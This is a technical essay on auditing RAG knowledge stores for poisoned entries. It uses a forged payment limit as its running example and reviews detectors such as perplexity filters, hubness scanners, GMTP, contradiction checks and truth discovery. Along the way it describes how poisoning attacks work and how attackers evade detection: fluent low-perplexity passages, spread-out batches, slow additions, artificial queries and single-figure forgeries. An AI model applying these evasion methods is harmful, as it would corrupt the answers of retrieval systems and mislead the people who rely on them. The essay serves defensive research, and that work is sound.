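Public sources can also be poisoned. *ADMIT* (2025) showed that poisoned evidence can mislead fact-checking systems that retrieve from outside sources. The danger is greatest when the store and the search draw on the same source. If a false entry came from an edited Wikipedia article, a search may return that article or a copy of it, which would seem to confirm the entry.

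### What a language model learned in training

The cheapest reference for checking entries is what a model has already learned. By the earlier estimates, having a model process every entry in the Wikipedia store and give a short verdict on each would cost between $80 and $1,600. An attacker who can only write to the store can't change what the model learned.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models' knowledge with 2,104 deliberately difficult questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. Without access to search, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% correctly, GPT-5 answered 55.8%, and the smaller GPT-5 mini answered only 16.0%. Newer models probably know more, but the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still matters for an audit, because small models make it cheap to read the whole store.

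A model also has a knowledge cutoff. The latest cutoff reported for the models tested in *BlindToChange* (October 2026), a study of how models handle recent changes, was January 2026. If a tax rate changed in July, such a model would still have the old rate and might label the correct new entry false. Models also learn some false information in training. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents about capital cities. At a dose of 1,000, the models gave the planted answer to direct questions at least 95.8% of the time.

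A model that has learned the correct answer may still not give it if a document contradicts it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. It then repeated each question, preceded by a sentence that confidently stated a wrong answer. For 100 of the questions, it also told the models that the document might contain errors and that they should use their own knowledge.

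| Model | Answered correctly with no document | Followed the false sentence | Followed it when told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 70.8% |

The instruction mattered far more than the choice of model, at least for the first three models. An auditor who shows a model an entry and asks a question about its subject will mostly get the entry's claim back. Asking the model to answer before showing it the false sentence helped only a little. GPT-5.5 still switched to the false answer for 94.6% of the most obscure subjects and 71.0% of the best known.

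A model can ignore a false document and still answer incorrectly, so the last column is less reassuring than it looks. Without any document, GPT-5.5 failed to answer 38% of the questions correctly. An auditor who checked true entries on these subjects against its answers could wrongly suspect up to 38% of those entries. The experiment used only false sentences, so it can't show how often the instruction would lead a model to reject a true one.

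An entry is harder to judge when it includes reasons or evidence for its claim. In the study by Wan and colleagues, models rated their belief in false claims from 1 to 5. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 when it saw the claim alone to 3.91 when it also saw fabricated evidence. An attacker might likewise write in a planted policy page that the company raised the limit to €50,000 to speed up small purchases.

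The auditor can avoid much of this influence by not showing the entry to the model. Software turns the entry into a question ("Who directed this film?"), the model answers from memory, and the software compares the answer with the entry. It helps to word the question in several ways, because a model's memory can contain contradictions. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes how these lead to different answers to differently worded questions. If the answers vary, the auditor shouldn't rely on any of them. If asked for the company's payment limit, a sensible model would answer "I don't know", which leaves nothing to compare with the entry.

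### Why a model knows least where the store matters most

Companies use RAG to supply facts that a model has not learned, so the model's own knowledge is a poor check on the entries for which the company built the store. It is a good check on entries that repeat what the model has already learned, but the company could have done without those. To audit the whole store this way, the operator would need a model that had already learned its contents, and a company with such a model would have little use for the store.

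In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the model scored 42.3% without retrieval, but some of that was luck because each question had four options. As a rough estimate, if the model picked at random whenever it lacked the answer, it had learned about 23% of the answers and provided no basis for judging entries about the other 77%. A larger model would have learned more of the answers, but a private payment limit is missing from the training data of models of any size. The company could train a model on its own documents, but the model would then learn any poison they contained.

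*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) covers a store of this kind, containing rules for military missions. One existing defence, TrustRAG, asks a model to resolve conflicts between the retrieved text and what it already knows. The paper does not test TrustRAG on these rules, partly because it was designed for general document collections. Instead, the paper uses the categories the rules were sorted into, which does not require knowing whether a rule is correct.

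One can object, with good support, that many poisoned claims concern public facts, which strong models know. Zou and colleagues targeted questions that Wikipedia can answer, and *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tested defences on two sets of such questions. Models answer these questions very reliably when they can use search and other tools. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of short factual questions, reports near-perfect scores for models with tools. A company store also contains public facts, and an attacker who edits Wikipedia will often be falsifying one.

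The results on conflicting documents strengthen the objection. A RAG system usually instructs its model to rely on the retrieved text, so it may repeat a false public fact that the model could have corrected. An auditor can give the same model the opposite instruction and catch the error. Using the same model for answering and auditing is therefore not a problem in itself, and the circularity comes from what the model knows.

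But we can infer little about what attackers will target from the questions used in research. Researchers use public questions because they need known answers to measure success. An attacker who wants money would gain more from changing a payment limit or a supplier's bank details, and one who expects an audit by a language model can choose facts that no model has learned. Recent public facts cause false alarms instead. When a tax rate changes, the correct new entry contradicts what the model learned, so false alarms will tend to be most common among the newest entries, which the company may have added because the model was out of date.

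The objection therefore holds for part of the store. An operator can estimate how large that part is by turning a sample of entries into questions and counting how many the model answers consistently without the store. On subjects where its answers are consistent, comparing them with the entries is a quick first check, and a web search can settle many of the disagreements. On other subjects, including payment limits, the operator needs an expert or an authoritative document.

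### What an auditor can judge without knowing the truth

Often neither is available for every entry. The auditor can then check whether an entry agrees with other entries, where it came from, how it affects answers, and whether its text or its position among the embeddings is abnormal. These checks don't require knowing the correct payment limit, but they can't prove that an entry is poisoned.

If one entry gives the limit as €5,000 and another as €50,000, they can't both be right about the same rule on the same date. The contradiction doesn't show which one is wrong, and they may come from different versions of the policy. González and Díaz (2026), in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, describe an audit that extracts facts from documents and lists the documents that disagree, but they state that it "does not certify factual truth".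 Entries that all agree can still be wrong, for instance if the attacker has replaced the only page that gives the limit.

An entry's origin is useful evidence because every attacker needs a way to write to the store. A payment policy uploaded from an account that has never handled finance documents deserves a closer look, though it may be genuine, since people change jobs and help colleagues. An insider in the finance department could also upload a forged policy from an account that normally handles finance documents.

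The auditor can see an entry's effect by removing it and asking the clerk's question again. If the answer changes from "no approval needed" to "approval needed", the entry influenced the answer, as a poisoned entry must. But the genuine policy page should influence the answer just as much, because the company put it in the store for that purpose.

Abnormal entries are worth examining because some attacks leave traces, such as unusual wording or a suspiciously close match to one question. But badly scanned pages and foreign-language contracts also look unusual, and a forged page in the house style may look normal.

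When poisoned entries are rare, an auditor may need several such signs to identify one. If one entry in 10,000 is poisoned, and a sign is 50 times as common among poisoned entries as among legitimate ones, an entry with that sign has about a 0.5% chance of being poisoned. A second, equally strong and independent sign raises the chance to 20%, and a third raises it to 93%.

The calculation assumes that the signs are independent, but among legitimate entries they often aren't. When a company really raises its payment limit, the new policy page contradicts the old one, changes the answers about approval, and may come from a new finance director whose account has never uploaded anything. The page would then show three of the signs for a single innocent reason. An auditor who deleted it because of the 93% figure would restore the old limit.

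## Entries that look unusual, and a limit on finding them that way

Software can measure how unusual each entry in a store is in several ways, without knowing whether any entry is true. Researchers first tested most of these measures on attacks that leave visible traces, such as strings of odd words that push a text up the search results. The measures work well against those attacks but much less well against an ordinary sentence with a wrong figure.

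### Surprising wording

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text word by word and, before each word, estimates how likely every possible next word is. If it gave the *n* words that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

If the model gives every word a probability of 1/30, the perplexity is 30. Ordinary prose typically scores in the tens, and a string of unrelated words can score in the thousands.

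*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter that removed every retrieved passage with a perplexity above 200. The filter removed at least 99.6% of the poisoned passages from a version of PoisonedRAG that adds 30 tokens chosen purely to raise similarity. Another attack adds words chosen to both raise similarity and sound natural. The filter removed between 2% and 87% of that attack's poisoned passages, depending on the question set and the embedding model.

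Zou and colleagues had already found that perplexity was a poor way to detect their own attack. Any cut-off that caught most of the planted texts also flagged a large share of the clean ones. They attribute this to GPT-4 having written the false passages in ordinary English. They name OpenAI's cl100k_base as the model they used to calculate perplexity, but it only splits text into tokens and assigns no probabilities, so their exact method is unclear. Later tests with a known model support their explanation, at least for fluent attacks.

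A perplexity cut-off also has to suit the store. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) found that 95% of legitimate passages in a Wikipedia collection scored below 48.6 with GPT-2, a small, older language model. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) gives typical ranges of 20–40 for web text and 50–80 for technical documentation. A cut-off of 50, chosen on Wikipedia, would therefore flag most of a technical manual.

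No cut-off would separate the forged payment limit from the real one. A language model can't predict the exact amount in either version of the sentence, so €50,000 should be about as surprising as €5,000.

### Length, position and duplicates

Other measures use only the embeddings. The norm of an embedding is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The payment entry at (0.9, 0.4) has a norm of about 0.98. An entry at (1.8, 0.8) points in the same direction but is twice as long, so its dot product with any question is twice as large. An attacker who optimises a text for a high dot product may therefore produce an unusually long embedding.

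Whether this happens depends on the embedding model. In tests by Kim and colleagues, a filter on the norm removed at least 95% of poisoned passages when the system used Contriever, but at most 13% when it used DPR. Even with Contriever, the filter also removed relevant passages, which on one question set lowered the ranking quality of the clean store from 0.60 to 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Many systems scale every embedding to a norm of 1, so the filter cannot distinguish poisoned passages from clean ones.

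An auditor can also ask how far an entry lies from the centre of the store. Thornton uses the formula

d(x) = 1 − cos(eₓ, ē)

where eₓ is the embedding of entry x and ē is the average of all embeddings in the store. The cosine is the dot product divided by both norms. It is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the distance runs from 0 to 2.

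Suppose most of the company's entries concern finance, and the centre is at (0.8, 0.6). The distance from the centre is about 0.03 for the payment entry at (0.9, 0.4) and about 1.43 for the entry about canteen hours at (0.1, −0.5). An auditor who started with the most distant entries would read about the canteen first. The forged €50,000 page would be almost the same distance from the centre as the genuine page it imitates.

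Thornton compared such measures on a store of 96,561 Wikipedia articles and a store of 67,941 questions and answers from a computer security forum. The planted passages contained harmful security advice, such as how to get around a login. Distance from the centre reached an F1 score of 0.182 on Wikipedia and 0.014 on the forum. A test for rare vocabulary reached 0.400 on Wikipedia and 0.010 on the forum. The planted passages blend in on the forum because words such as "bypass" and "injection", which are rare in an encyclopedia, are common there.

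These figures are rough. The samples were small, Thornton calls the results exploratory, and one pair of numbers is inconsistent. The vocabulary test reportedly caught two thirds of the planted forum passages with about 68 false alarms, which would give an F1 score of at least 0.05, five times the best score reported. The direction of the difference is still plausible, and it is a problem for company stores, because a forged finance policy will use the same vocabulary as the many real finance documents around it.

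Checking for duplicates also takes little compute, and it might catch several texts that an attacker may have planted for one question. Zou and colleagues used a hash function, which turns each text into a short fingerprint, to find and remove identical texts. The attack success rate didn't change on any of the three question sets, because each planted text had its own wording.

A looser test would look for entries with nearly identical embeddings. It would find the forged payment page, which closely resembles the genuine one, along with the many other near-duplicates in a company store, such as last year's policy, contracts written from one template, and neighbouring passages that overlap. The test is useful for choosing pairs of entries to read side by side, but it doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

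### Entries that too many questions retrieve

Some entries, called hubs, have embeddings that lie close to those of an unusually large number of questions. Hubs occur naturally in data with hundreds of dimensions, but an attacker can also construct one to make a single planted entry come up in answers on many unrelated subjects.

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner that searches an existing store for hubs. The scanner takes a sample of questions, or of points spread across the store if no real questions are available. It retrieves the closest entries for each one and counts how often each entry appears, giving more weight to high ranks. It then measures how far each count is from the median, in units of the typical deviation from the median. The median suits this better than an average, which a few extreme hubs would distort.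 The scanner also checks whether an entry comes up for questions on many unrelated subjects, as a constructed hub does.

The 0.2% of entries that the scanner scored highest included 90% of the planted hubs, and the top 0.4% included all of them. Two of the three test collections consisted of images. For the Wikipedia store of 2.68 million entries, reviewing the top 0.4% would mean reading about 10,700 entries, which is manageable if the operator has reason to fear this kind of attack.

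Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, apply a similar test to each document before it enters the store. Their hub score is

h(d) = (number of sample questions whose top 10 the document would enter) / (number of sample questions)

Pathak and Sharma set the threshold so that the gate would stop about 1% of legitimate documents. At that setting, it stopped any document that would reach the top 10 for about four or more of the 5,571 sample questions. The gate caught all the broad hubs in the main test and flagged only 1.1% of legitimate overview pages and definitions. But it also flagged 86% of natural hubs, defined as the 1% of entries that questions retrieve most often. In a company store, these would include the pages that employees rely on most. They conclude that the hub score can't separate natural hubs from planted ones and that an operator needs to know where an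 entry came from.

Poison aimed at one question isn't a hub, and Pathak and Sharma left such attacks out of this study. In the main tests by Zou and colleagues, the planted texts were retrieved for only 0.3% to 0.9% of 1,000 questions the attacker had not targeted. The forged payment limit would probably be retrieved for a few questions about approvals, as the genuine one is.

### Why GMTP needs a question

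Perplexity averages over a whole text, so a few odd words can disappear among many ordinary ones. GMTP (gradient-based masked token probability), the method that Kim and colleagues propose, examines only the words that matter for retrieval. It works in three steps:

1. For a given question and entry, it calculates how strongly each token in the entry affects the similarity score, and selects up to ten tokens with the strongest effect.
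2. It hides each of these tokens in turn and has a small language model estimate how likely the original token is in that position.
3. It averages the five lowest estimates, and removes the entry if the result is below a tenth of the usual value for relevant entries.

The first step uses a gradient, which measures how much the similarity score between an entry and a question would change if the numbers representing a token changed slightly. Without a question, there is no score and no gradient, so the method can't choose which tokens to hide. This is why GMTP, in its published form, is a query-time filter.

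GMTP works well against the attacks it was designed to detect. In one test, the average estimate was about 29% for relevant entries and 0.02% for poisoned ones. In the main experiments, GMTP removed at least 96.7% of the retrieved poisoned entries, including natural-sounding ones that the perplexity filter often missed. It removed at most about 5% of legitimate entries. Ranking quality fell more than that would suggest, in one case from 0.515 to 0.386 on a clean store, presumably because the false alarms affected relevant entries more than others.

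To use GMTP in an audit, the operator would have to supply questions, either from past logs or by having a language model write some for each entry. Kim and colleagues didn't test this. Neither source is certain to include the question the attacker targeted, and the tokens that raise an entry's similarity to one question may have little effect on its similarity to another.

GMTP also depends on the attacker having optimised some tokens. When the attack optimised only one, GMTP removed between 50% and 70% of the PoisonedRAG passages that the system retrieved. Kim and colleagues expect it to struggle with false text that somebody wrote without optimising any tokens, but they didn't test this. In the sentence about the payment limit, GMTP might hide the amount itself. The language model would also find the genuine limit, €5,000, hard to guess, so GMTP could just as easily remove the genuine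 policy.

### An attack written to pass the tests

SilentRetrieval is an attack designed to avoid these traces. It produces one fluent passage per target question and rejects any draft with a perplexity above 50. On Natural Questions, the system retrieved the planted passage for 84.6% of the target questions, and the model endorsed the false answer for 57.5%. The planted passages had an average perplexity of 32.4, compared with 28.4 for legitimate ones.

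Qian ran four detectors on passages from this attack and from older attacks. The table shows the share of planted passages that each detector caught.

| Detector | Older attack with unreadable text | PoisonedRAG | SilentRetrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 50 | 94.2% | 78.6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 asked to filter suspicious text | 89.3% | 71.4% | 14.2% |
| Classifier trained on the older attack | 67.8% | 52.3% | 34.2% |
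| Mahalanobis distance | 72.4% | 58.9% | 31.6% |

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding is from the centre, adjusted for how widely the legitimate embeddings vary in each direction. An entry counts as unusual if it differs from the others in a direction in which they vary little.

Catching 8.7% is close to guessing, because the cut-off of 50 is just above the 95th percentile for legitimate passages and so would flag nearly 5% of those too. The results don't include a false-positive rate for the other three detectors. Without one, we can't tell whether the classifier's 34.2% is useful. It would be a strong result if the classifier flagged only 1% of legitimate entries, but no better than guessing if it flagged 34% of them.

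A stricter cut-off would do little to stop the attacker. When Qian limited the planted passages to a perplexity of 30, the system still retrieved them for 76.3% of the targets. A defender who used the same cut-off would flag a large share of legitimate passages, because their average perplexity is close to 30.

People did slightly better than chance. Ten annotators with research experience in language processing flagged 14.7% of SilentRetrieval passages as suspicious and 7.3% of legitimate ones. With 150 passages of each kind, this difference could still be due to luck. The annotators flagged 83.3% of the unreadable passages, which shows they were paying attention.

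### A bound on what a detector can achieve

Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, argue that for one class of detectors, no better measure would fix these failures. They reached this result by attacking their own gate.

Their attacker adds ten passages that lie close to one target question and to few others. Each passage has a low hub score, so it passes the gate, but together they fill the top 10 results for that question. In a test with a complete RAG system, the model repeated the planted claim for 88% of the target questions. The claim was a made-up code that the passages presented as the correct answer, so the test is better evidence of how readily the model repeats retrieved text than of how convincing a realistic lie would be.

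The researchers then added two tests that examine all new passages together, looking for passages that resemble each other and passages that are retrieved for the same sample questions. An attacker who spread the passages out a little could still hold 4.5 of the ten places on average. Tightening the thresholds until the tests flagged 10% of legitimate uploads didn't change this. On a second store, built from general web content, the attacker held 7.8 places.

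The bound explains why such tests may fail. It covers any detector that sees only the embeddings of a batch of new entries and a fixed set of sample questions. Attack batches follow some probability distribution A, and legitimate batches of the same size follow a distribution B. Recall is the share of attack batches that the detector flags, which is one minus the miss rate. Then

recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV(A, B)

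TV stands for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that distributions A and B assign to any one event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

For example, suppose a detector measures only whether the entries in a batch are tightly clustered, moderately close or far apart. Among attack batches, 30% are tight, 50% moderate and 20% loose. Among legitimate batches, the shares are 25%, 50% and 25%. The probability of any event differs by at most five percentage points between attack and legitimate batches, so the distance is 0.05. An operator who accepts 1% false positives can then catch at most 6% of attacks, whatever rule the detector applies. The best achievable recall may be lower than this bound. Here, flagging one in 25 tight batches gives 1% false positives and a recall of only 1.2%.

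To prove the bound, let F be the set of batches that the detector flags. Its recall is the probability that an attack batch falls in F, and its false-positive rate is the probability that a legitimate batch falls in F. The difference between these two probabilities is at most the largest such difference over all sets, which is the total variation distance. A detector that decides partly at random is an average of deterministic detectors, so the bound holds for it too.

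The attacker can lower the ceiling by choosing how far to spread the passages, and will prefer the spread that makes an attack look most like a legitimate upload. But the inequality holds for any two distributions. It is a serious obstacle only if the distance between them is small, and the proof doesn't show that it is.

### How common are the uploads that look like attacks?

Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of attack and legitimate batches to find out how well the two can be told apart. They gave it every relevant measure they could compute from the embeddings and sample questions, including hub scores, similarities within the batch and the shape of the group.

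The classifier separated attack batches from ordinary uploads perfectly (AUROC 1.00), whether the ordinary uploads were on random topics, the most tightly grouped topics or niche topics that few sample questions covered. Attack batches have to lie where there are few sample questions to get past the gate, and the classifier could recognise that location.

For a harder comparison, the researchers then took batches of real entries on one topic and placed their embeddings at the kind of location an attack would use. Against these batches, the classifier's AUROC was 0.46, about the same as guessing. With the threshold set for 1% false positives overall in a stream of legitimate uploads that included such batches, the classifier caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the relocated batches.

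The classifier's failure on relocated batches is some evidence that the distance between the distributions is small, because the classifier did so well elsewhere. But it doesn't prove that no detector could separate them. A classifier that succeeds proves that two distributions differ, while one that fails may only have lacked the right features or enough examples.

The relocated batches are also artificial, because the researchers moved embeddings to positions that no real document had produced. They argue that someone who uploads niche content would produce similar batches, but the real niche topics in their own store were easy to tell from attacks. The 4.2% therefore depends on how often legitimate uploads land in such positions.

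Suppose a share *s* of legitimate batches looks exactly like an attack. A detector that flags a share *r* of attacks must then flag the same share of those batches, so its overall false-positive rate is at least *s* × *r*. If the operator accepts a false-positive rate of at most 1%, recall (*r*) can't exceed 1% divided by *s*.

| Share of legitimate batches that look like attacks | Highest possible recall at 1% false positives |
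|---|---|
| 26% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% or less | 100% |

The first row corresponds to the published test. The classifier flagged 1% of the legitimate stream overall and 3.8% of relocated batches, so if it flagged no ordinary uploads, relocated batches made up about 26% of that stream. Few operators would see a share that high in a mature store with many recorded questions. If the share were 1%, the same classifier might catch nearly every attack of this kind.

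A young company store could be closer to the published case. When a company buys a subsidiary, it may add thousands of documents on subjects nobody has asked about yet. An operator with few recorded questions also has a poorer map of the store. When Pathak and Sharma cut the number of sample questions from 5,570 to 1,114, the share of places the attacker could hold rose from 44% to 88%.

An operator can estimate what share of genuine uploads to their own store resemble attacks by simulating some attacks in a copy of the store, training a classifier to recognise them, and counting how many of last year's uploads it flags. This assumes that last year's uploads were clean, but a few poisoned batches among hundreds would change the estimate very little.

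### From new arrivals to a whole store

The inequality also holds for an audit. If poisoned and legitimate entries look alike in everything the auditor can examine, no method of combining the evidence will separate them. However, the measured 4.2% doesn't apply to an auditor who can also see text, dates and query logs, because each additional kind of evidence can increase the distance between the distributions of poisoned and legitimate entries and never reduces it.

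The entries' text is the most obvious addition. Pathak and Sharma describe their result as covering every filter that acts before an entry joins the store, but their definition leaves out any detector that reads the entries. They did test perplexity, and their fluent attack passages had a median of 33, compared with 41 for legitimate texts, so a filter set for 1% false positives caught none of the attack passages. This rules out perplexity, but a language model that read the ten passages together would probably notice that they all gave the same strange code as the correct answer.

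Reading helps less when only one figure has been altered. The sentence with €50,000 looks like thousands of genuine policy sentences, so the distance would be close to zero for a detector given only that sentence. An auditor who also sees the older page with €5,000 can tell that the two entries conflict. But a real change of policy would produce the same conflict, so the distance would still be well below 1.

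To test entries in batches, an auditor needs to know which ones arrived together, and can reconstruct this from their dates. But if an attacker adds one passage a month, no batch contains more than one of them. Pathak and Sharma show a similar weakness in stores split across several machines. If each machine checks only its own new entries, an attacker can place one passage on each, and no machine will detect a group. A company that audits its store department by department could miss a group of passages in the same way.

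Unusual entries can be harder to identify in an audit than at a gate, which compares new documents with a store that the operator assumes is clean. In an audit, poisoned entries may already have shifted the averages and thresholds that define what is normal. A handful of entries among millions would have almost no effect, but a large attack on a small folder could make its own entries look typical.

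### Which questions retrieve an entry

Query logs record how people use the entries, which can't be seen in the text or the embeddings. Pathak and Sharma built a second detector that runs after questions have arrived and combines two signals: the share of a question's top 10 entries that were added to the store recently, and the number of different questions that retrieve the same group of new entries. A genuine upload on a new topic should come up for various questions about it, while the attack passages come up almost only for the one question they target.

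The researchers tested the detector with attacks on 300 questions and 300 legitimate new uploads. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught every attack. It also flagged none of the 714 ordinary questions that had retrieved legitimate new entries. The earlier classifier, which had no access to the questions, caught 4.2% of attacks at the same false-positive rate.

The margin may be small in practice. If each of the 714 questions retrieved entries from only one upload, an upload attracted 2.4 questions on average. In a small company, a genuine new policy might attract just one, from the only clerk it affects, and would then look much like an attack. The detector also relies on the attacker filling most of the top 10. A single planted entry, such as the €50,000 page, would take only one of the ten places. The test didn't include that case, although CorruptRAG needs only one text to succeed.

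Thornton tested a simpler use of query logs, which compares how often an entry comes up for sensitive questions and for harmless ones:

score = sensitive retrievals / (sensitive retrievals + harmless retrievals)

An entry that comes up only for sensitive questions scores 1. This measure was the best of those Thornton compared, with an F1 score of 0.632 on Wikipedia and 0.171 on the security forum. It would be hard to use on the payment limit, because the genuine policy page should also come up mainly for questions about payments.

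Pathak and Sharma list four ways in which an attacker could weaken their own detector:

- The attacker can target popular questions and settle for only some of the places in the top 10.
- The attacker can spread the planted entries over several questions that people really ask, so that no group seems to serve only one.
- The attacker can add entries slowly, so that the early ones no longer count as recent.
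- The attacker can send artificial questions to create the appearance of demand.

An audit can handle slow additions better than a live monitor because the auditor can examine years of uploads instead of the past few weeks. But almost every entry was new at some point, so a longer window also includes more legitimate entries that only one question ever retrieved.

Artificial questions are a greater problem in a company, because an insider already has access to the assistant and can ask it about payment approvals in a dozen different ways. Counting the employees who asked, instead of the questions, would make the count harder to inflate if the log records who asked and the insider can't use other people's accounts.

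Entries that no question has retrieved don't appear in the log. An auditor could have a language model write questions and see which entries they retrieve, but the auditor still wouldn't know whether any employee had a genuine reason to ask them.

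## Entries that contradict one another

Software does not need the correct figure to search a store for contradictions like the one between the €50,000 entry and the genuine policy page. It will also find contradictions between legitimate entries, and someone then has to decide which entry is right in each case.

### Turning entries into comparable claims

A contradiction check has four steps:

1. A language model splits each entry into claims, which are short statements that each give one fact.
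2. Software finds other claims on the same subject.
3. A model labels each pair of claims as agreeing, contradicting or unrelated, a task called natural language inference (NLI).
4. Software groups the contradictions by subject and lists the entries behind each one.

Splitting the entries matters because a forged policy page may differ from the genuine one in only one figure. A model that compared whole pages could easily judge that they agree.

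González and Díaz replace the search and the labelling with a simple lookup. A language model writes each claim as an entity, a relation and a value, and records which document it came from. The two payment entries would become:

- policy page: (supplier payments, approval limit, €5,000)
- planted entry: (supplier payments, approval limit, €50,000)

The software groups claims that have the same entity and relation, and reports a conflict when two documents in a group give different values. It therefore never has to compare every pair of entries in the store. The store's consistency score is

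1 − (number of groups with a conflict) / (number of groups)

González and Díaz tested this on small collections about physics, medicine, history, geography and biology. One collection held five clean documents and five altered copies with plausible wrong values, such as 250,000 km/s for the speed of light. The framework reported conflicts in 58 of 882 groups, a score of 0.93. It reported none in the clean documents alone, but each of those covered a different subject, so contradictions were unlikely. The test is therefore weak evidence of how many false alarms the framework would raise in a real store.

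The method can miss a conflict during extraction or matching. The language model extracted 34 of 40 reference facts, or 85%. If it misses facts independently in two documents, it will extract both sides of a conflict only about 72% of the time. The lookup then has to match the two claims, but it ignores only differences in capital letters and accents, so "Spain" and "Kingdom of Spain" end up in separate groups. "Approval limit for supplier payments" and "invoices that need sign-off" would also be separated, and the software would never compare their figures.

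The nearest-neighbour search described earlier avoids this problem, because it compares embeddings instead of labels. (RAGShield, a defence against altered figures, also compares numbers from several sources.)

Testing the assistant's answers can't replace these checks. In four of the cases that González and Díaz describe, the assistant answered correctly even though the retrieved passages contained a conflicting value. One passage dated the execution of Louis XVI to 28 January 1793 instead of 21 January. A different question, or a different model, might have produced the wrong date.

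### How often honest entries conflict

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) measured how often facts in the English Wikipedia contradict each other. Its system, CLAIRE, has a language model search the encyclopedia for passages that might contradict a given fact. The model can look up unfamiliar terms and check whether similar names refer to the same person. It then gives the fact a score between 0 and 1, and a person reviews the evidence.

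CLAIRE keeps looking for a passage that contradicts a claim even after finding one that supports it, whereas an ordinary fact-checking system could stop there. In one example, an article says a French nobleman received a title in 1515, but a table in another article dates the title's creation 23 years earlier.

The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of those, or 3.3% of the full sample, contradicted something else in Wikipedia. The 99% confidence interval is 1.6% to 5.0%. The researchers treat their estimate as a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions.

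Even if only a few per cent of the facts in a store conflict, a planted entry is hard to find among them. Suppose the 2,000-entry supplier folder contains ten facts per entry, and conflicts are as common there as in Wikipedia. CLAIRE would flag about 1,260 of the 20,000 facts. About 660 of those would be real conflicts, almost none of them planted. At two minutes each, reviewing the flagged facts would take about 42 hours. On the same assumptions, the Wikipedia store of 2.68 million entries would produce 1.7 million flagged facts, which would take one person 27 years to review.

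The rate of contradictions in a company's knowledge store could be higher or lower. A company states many of its facts only once, which leaves fewer chances for conflict, but it may also keep several versions of the same policy.

The type of error doesn't distinguish planted conflicts from honest ones either. Semnani and colleagues collected 331 facts that contradicted others, and 54.7% of these contradictions were numerical. The figures differed by a single unit, often a year, in 23.0% of all the contradictions and by more in 31.7%. A payment limit with an extra zero would therefore belong to the largest group of honest errors.

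Automatic detection of contradictions was only moderately accurate. CLAIRE reached an AUROC of 0.751 on the test half of a collection of 955 facts. A much simpler system, which retrieved 20 passages and asked a model once whether they contradicted the fact, reached 0.730. These tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current models would probably do better.

Better models can't fix every false alarm, though, because some arise when claims are extracted without their context. CLAIRE sometimes compared facts from different periods when the extracted claims had no dates. If an entry gives the limit as €50,000 until 2022 and the extracted claim omits the date, the software will report a false conflict. CLAIRE also confused different people who shared a name, and treated rounded figures and differing opinions as contradictions.

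Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with other tools of their choice. An operator can start with the conflicts that could cause serious harm, such as those about payment limits and bank details.

### Which side is right?

A majority vote is the simplest way to settle a conflict. If three entries give the limit as €5,000 and one gives €50,000, €5,000 wins. But a vote gives a hasty meeting note as much weight as the finance handbook, and it can't settle a conflict between two entries.

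Truth discovery, a family of methods that predates RAG, estimates the reliability of sources and the truth of claims together. A claim is more likely to be true if reliable sources make it, and a source is more reliable if its claims are likely to be true. Each estimate depends on the other, so the software starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the results settle.

TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu published in 2007, is an early example. In a slightly simplified form, it works as follows:

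1. Give every source a reliability t of 0.9.
2. Convert each reliability into a weight, τ = −ln(1 − t).
3. For each claim, add up the weights of the sources that make it. Call the total σ.
4. Subtract half the support for rival claims: σ* = σ − ½ × (σ of the rivals).
5. Convert the result into a confidence between 0 and 1: s = 1 / (1 + e^(−σ*)).
6. Set each source's reliability to the average confidence of its claims, and return to step 2.

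Suppose three folders in the company store make these claims:

| Subject | Finance folder | HR folder | Supplier portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment limit without approval | €5,000 | no claim | €50,000 |
| Hotel limit per night | €180 | €180 | €220 |

In the first round, every source has a weight of 2.30. The €180 claim has two sources, so its σ is 4.61. The software subtracts half of the €220 claim's 2.30, which leaves 3.45 and gives a confidence of 0.97. For the €220 claim, it subtracts half of 4.61 from 2.30, which leaves 0 and gives a confidence of 0.50. The two payment limits have one source each, so both get 0.76.

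The portal's reliability then falls because it disagreed with the other two folders about hotels, and this lowers confidence in its payment limit.

| Round | Confidence in €5,000 | Confidence in €50,000 | Reliability of finance folder | Reliability of portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.17 |

A majority vote on the payment limit would have been a tie. TruthFinder breaks the tie only because the portal was also wrong about hotels. If the portal had given the correct hotel limit, its record would have matched the finance folder's, and the two payment limits would have stayed tied however long the calculation ran. A careful attacker would therefore forge one figure in an otherwise accurate source.

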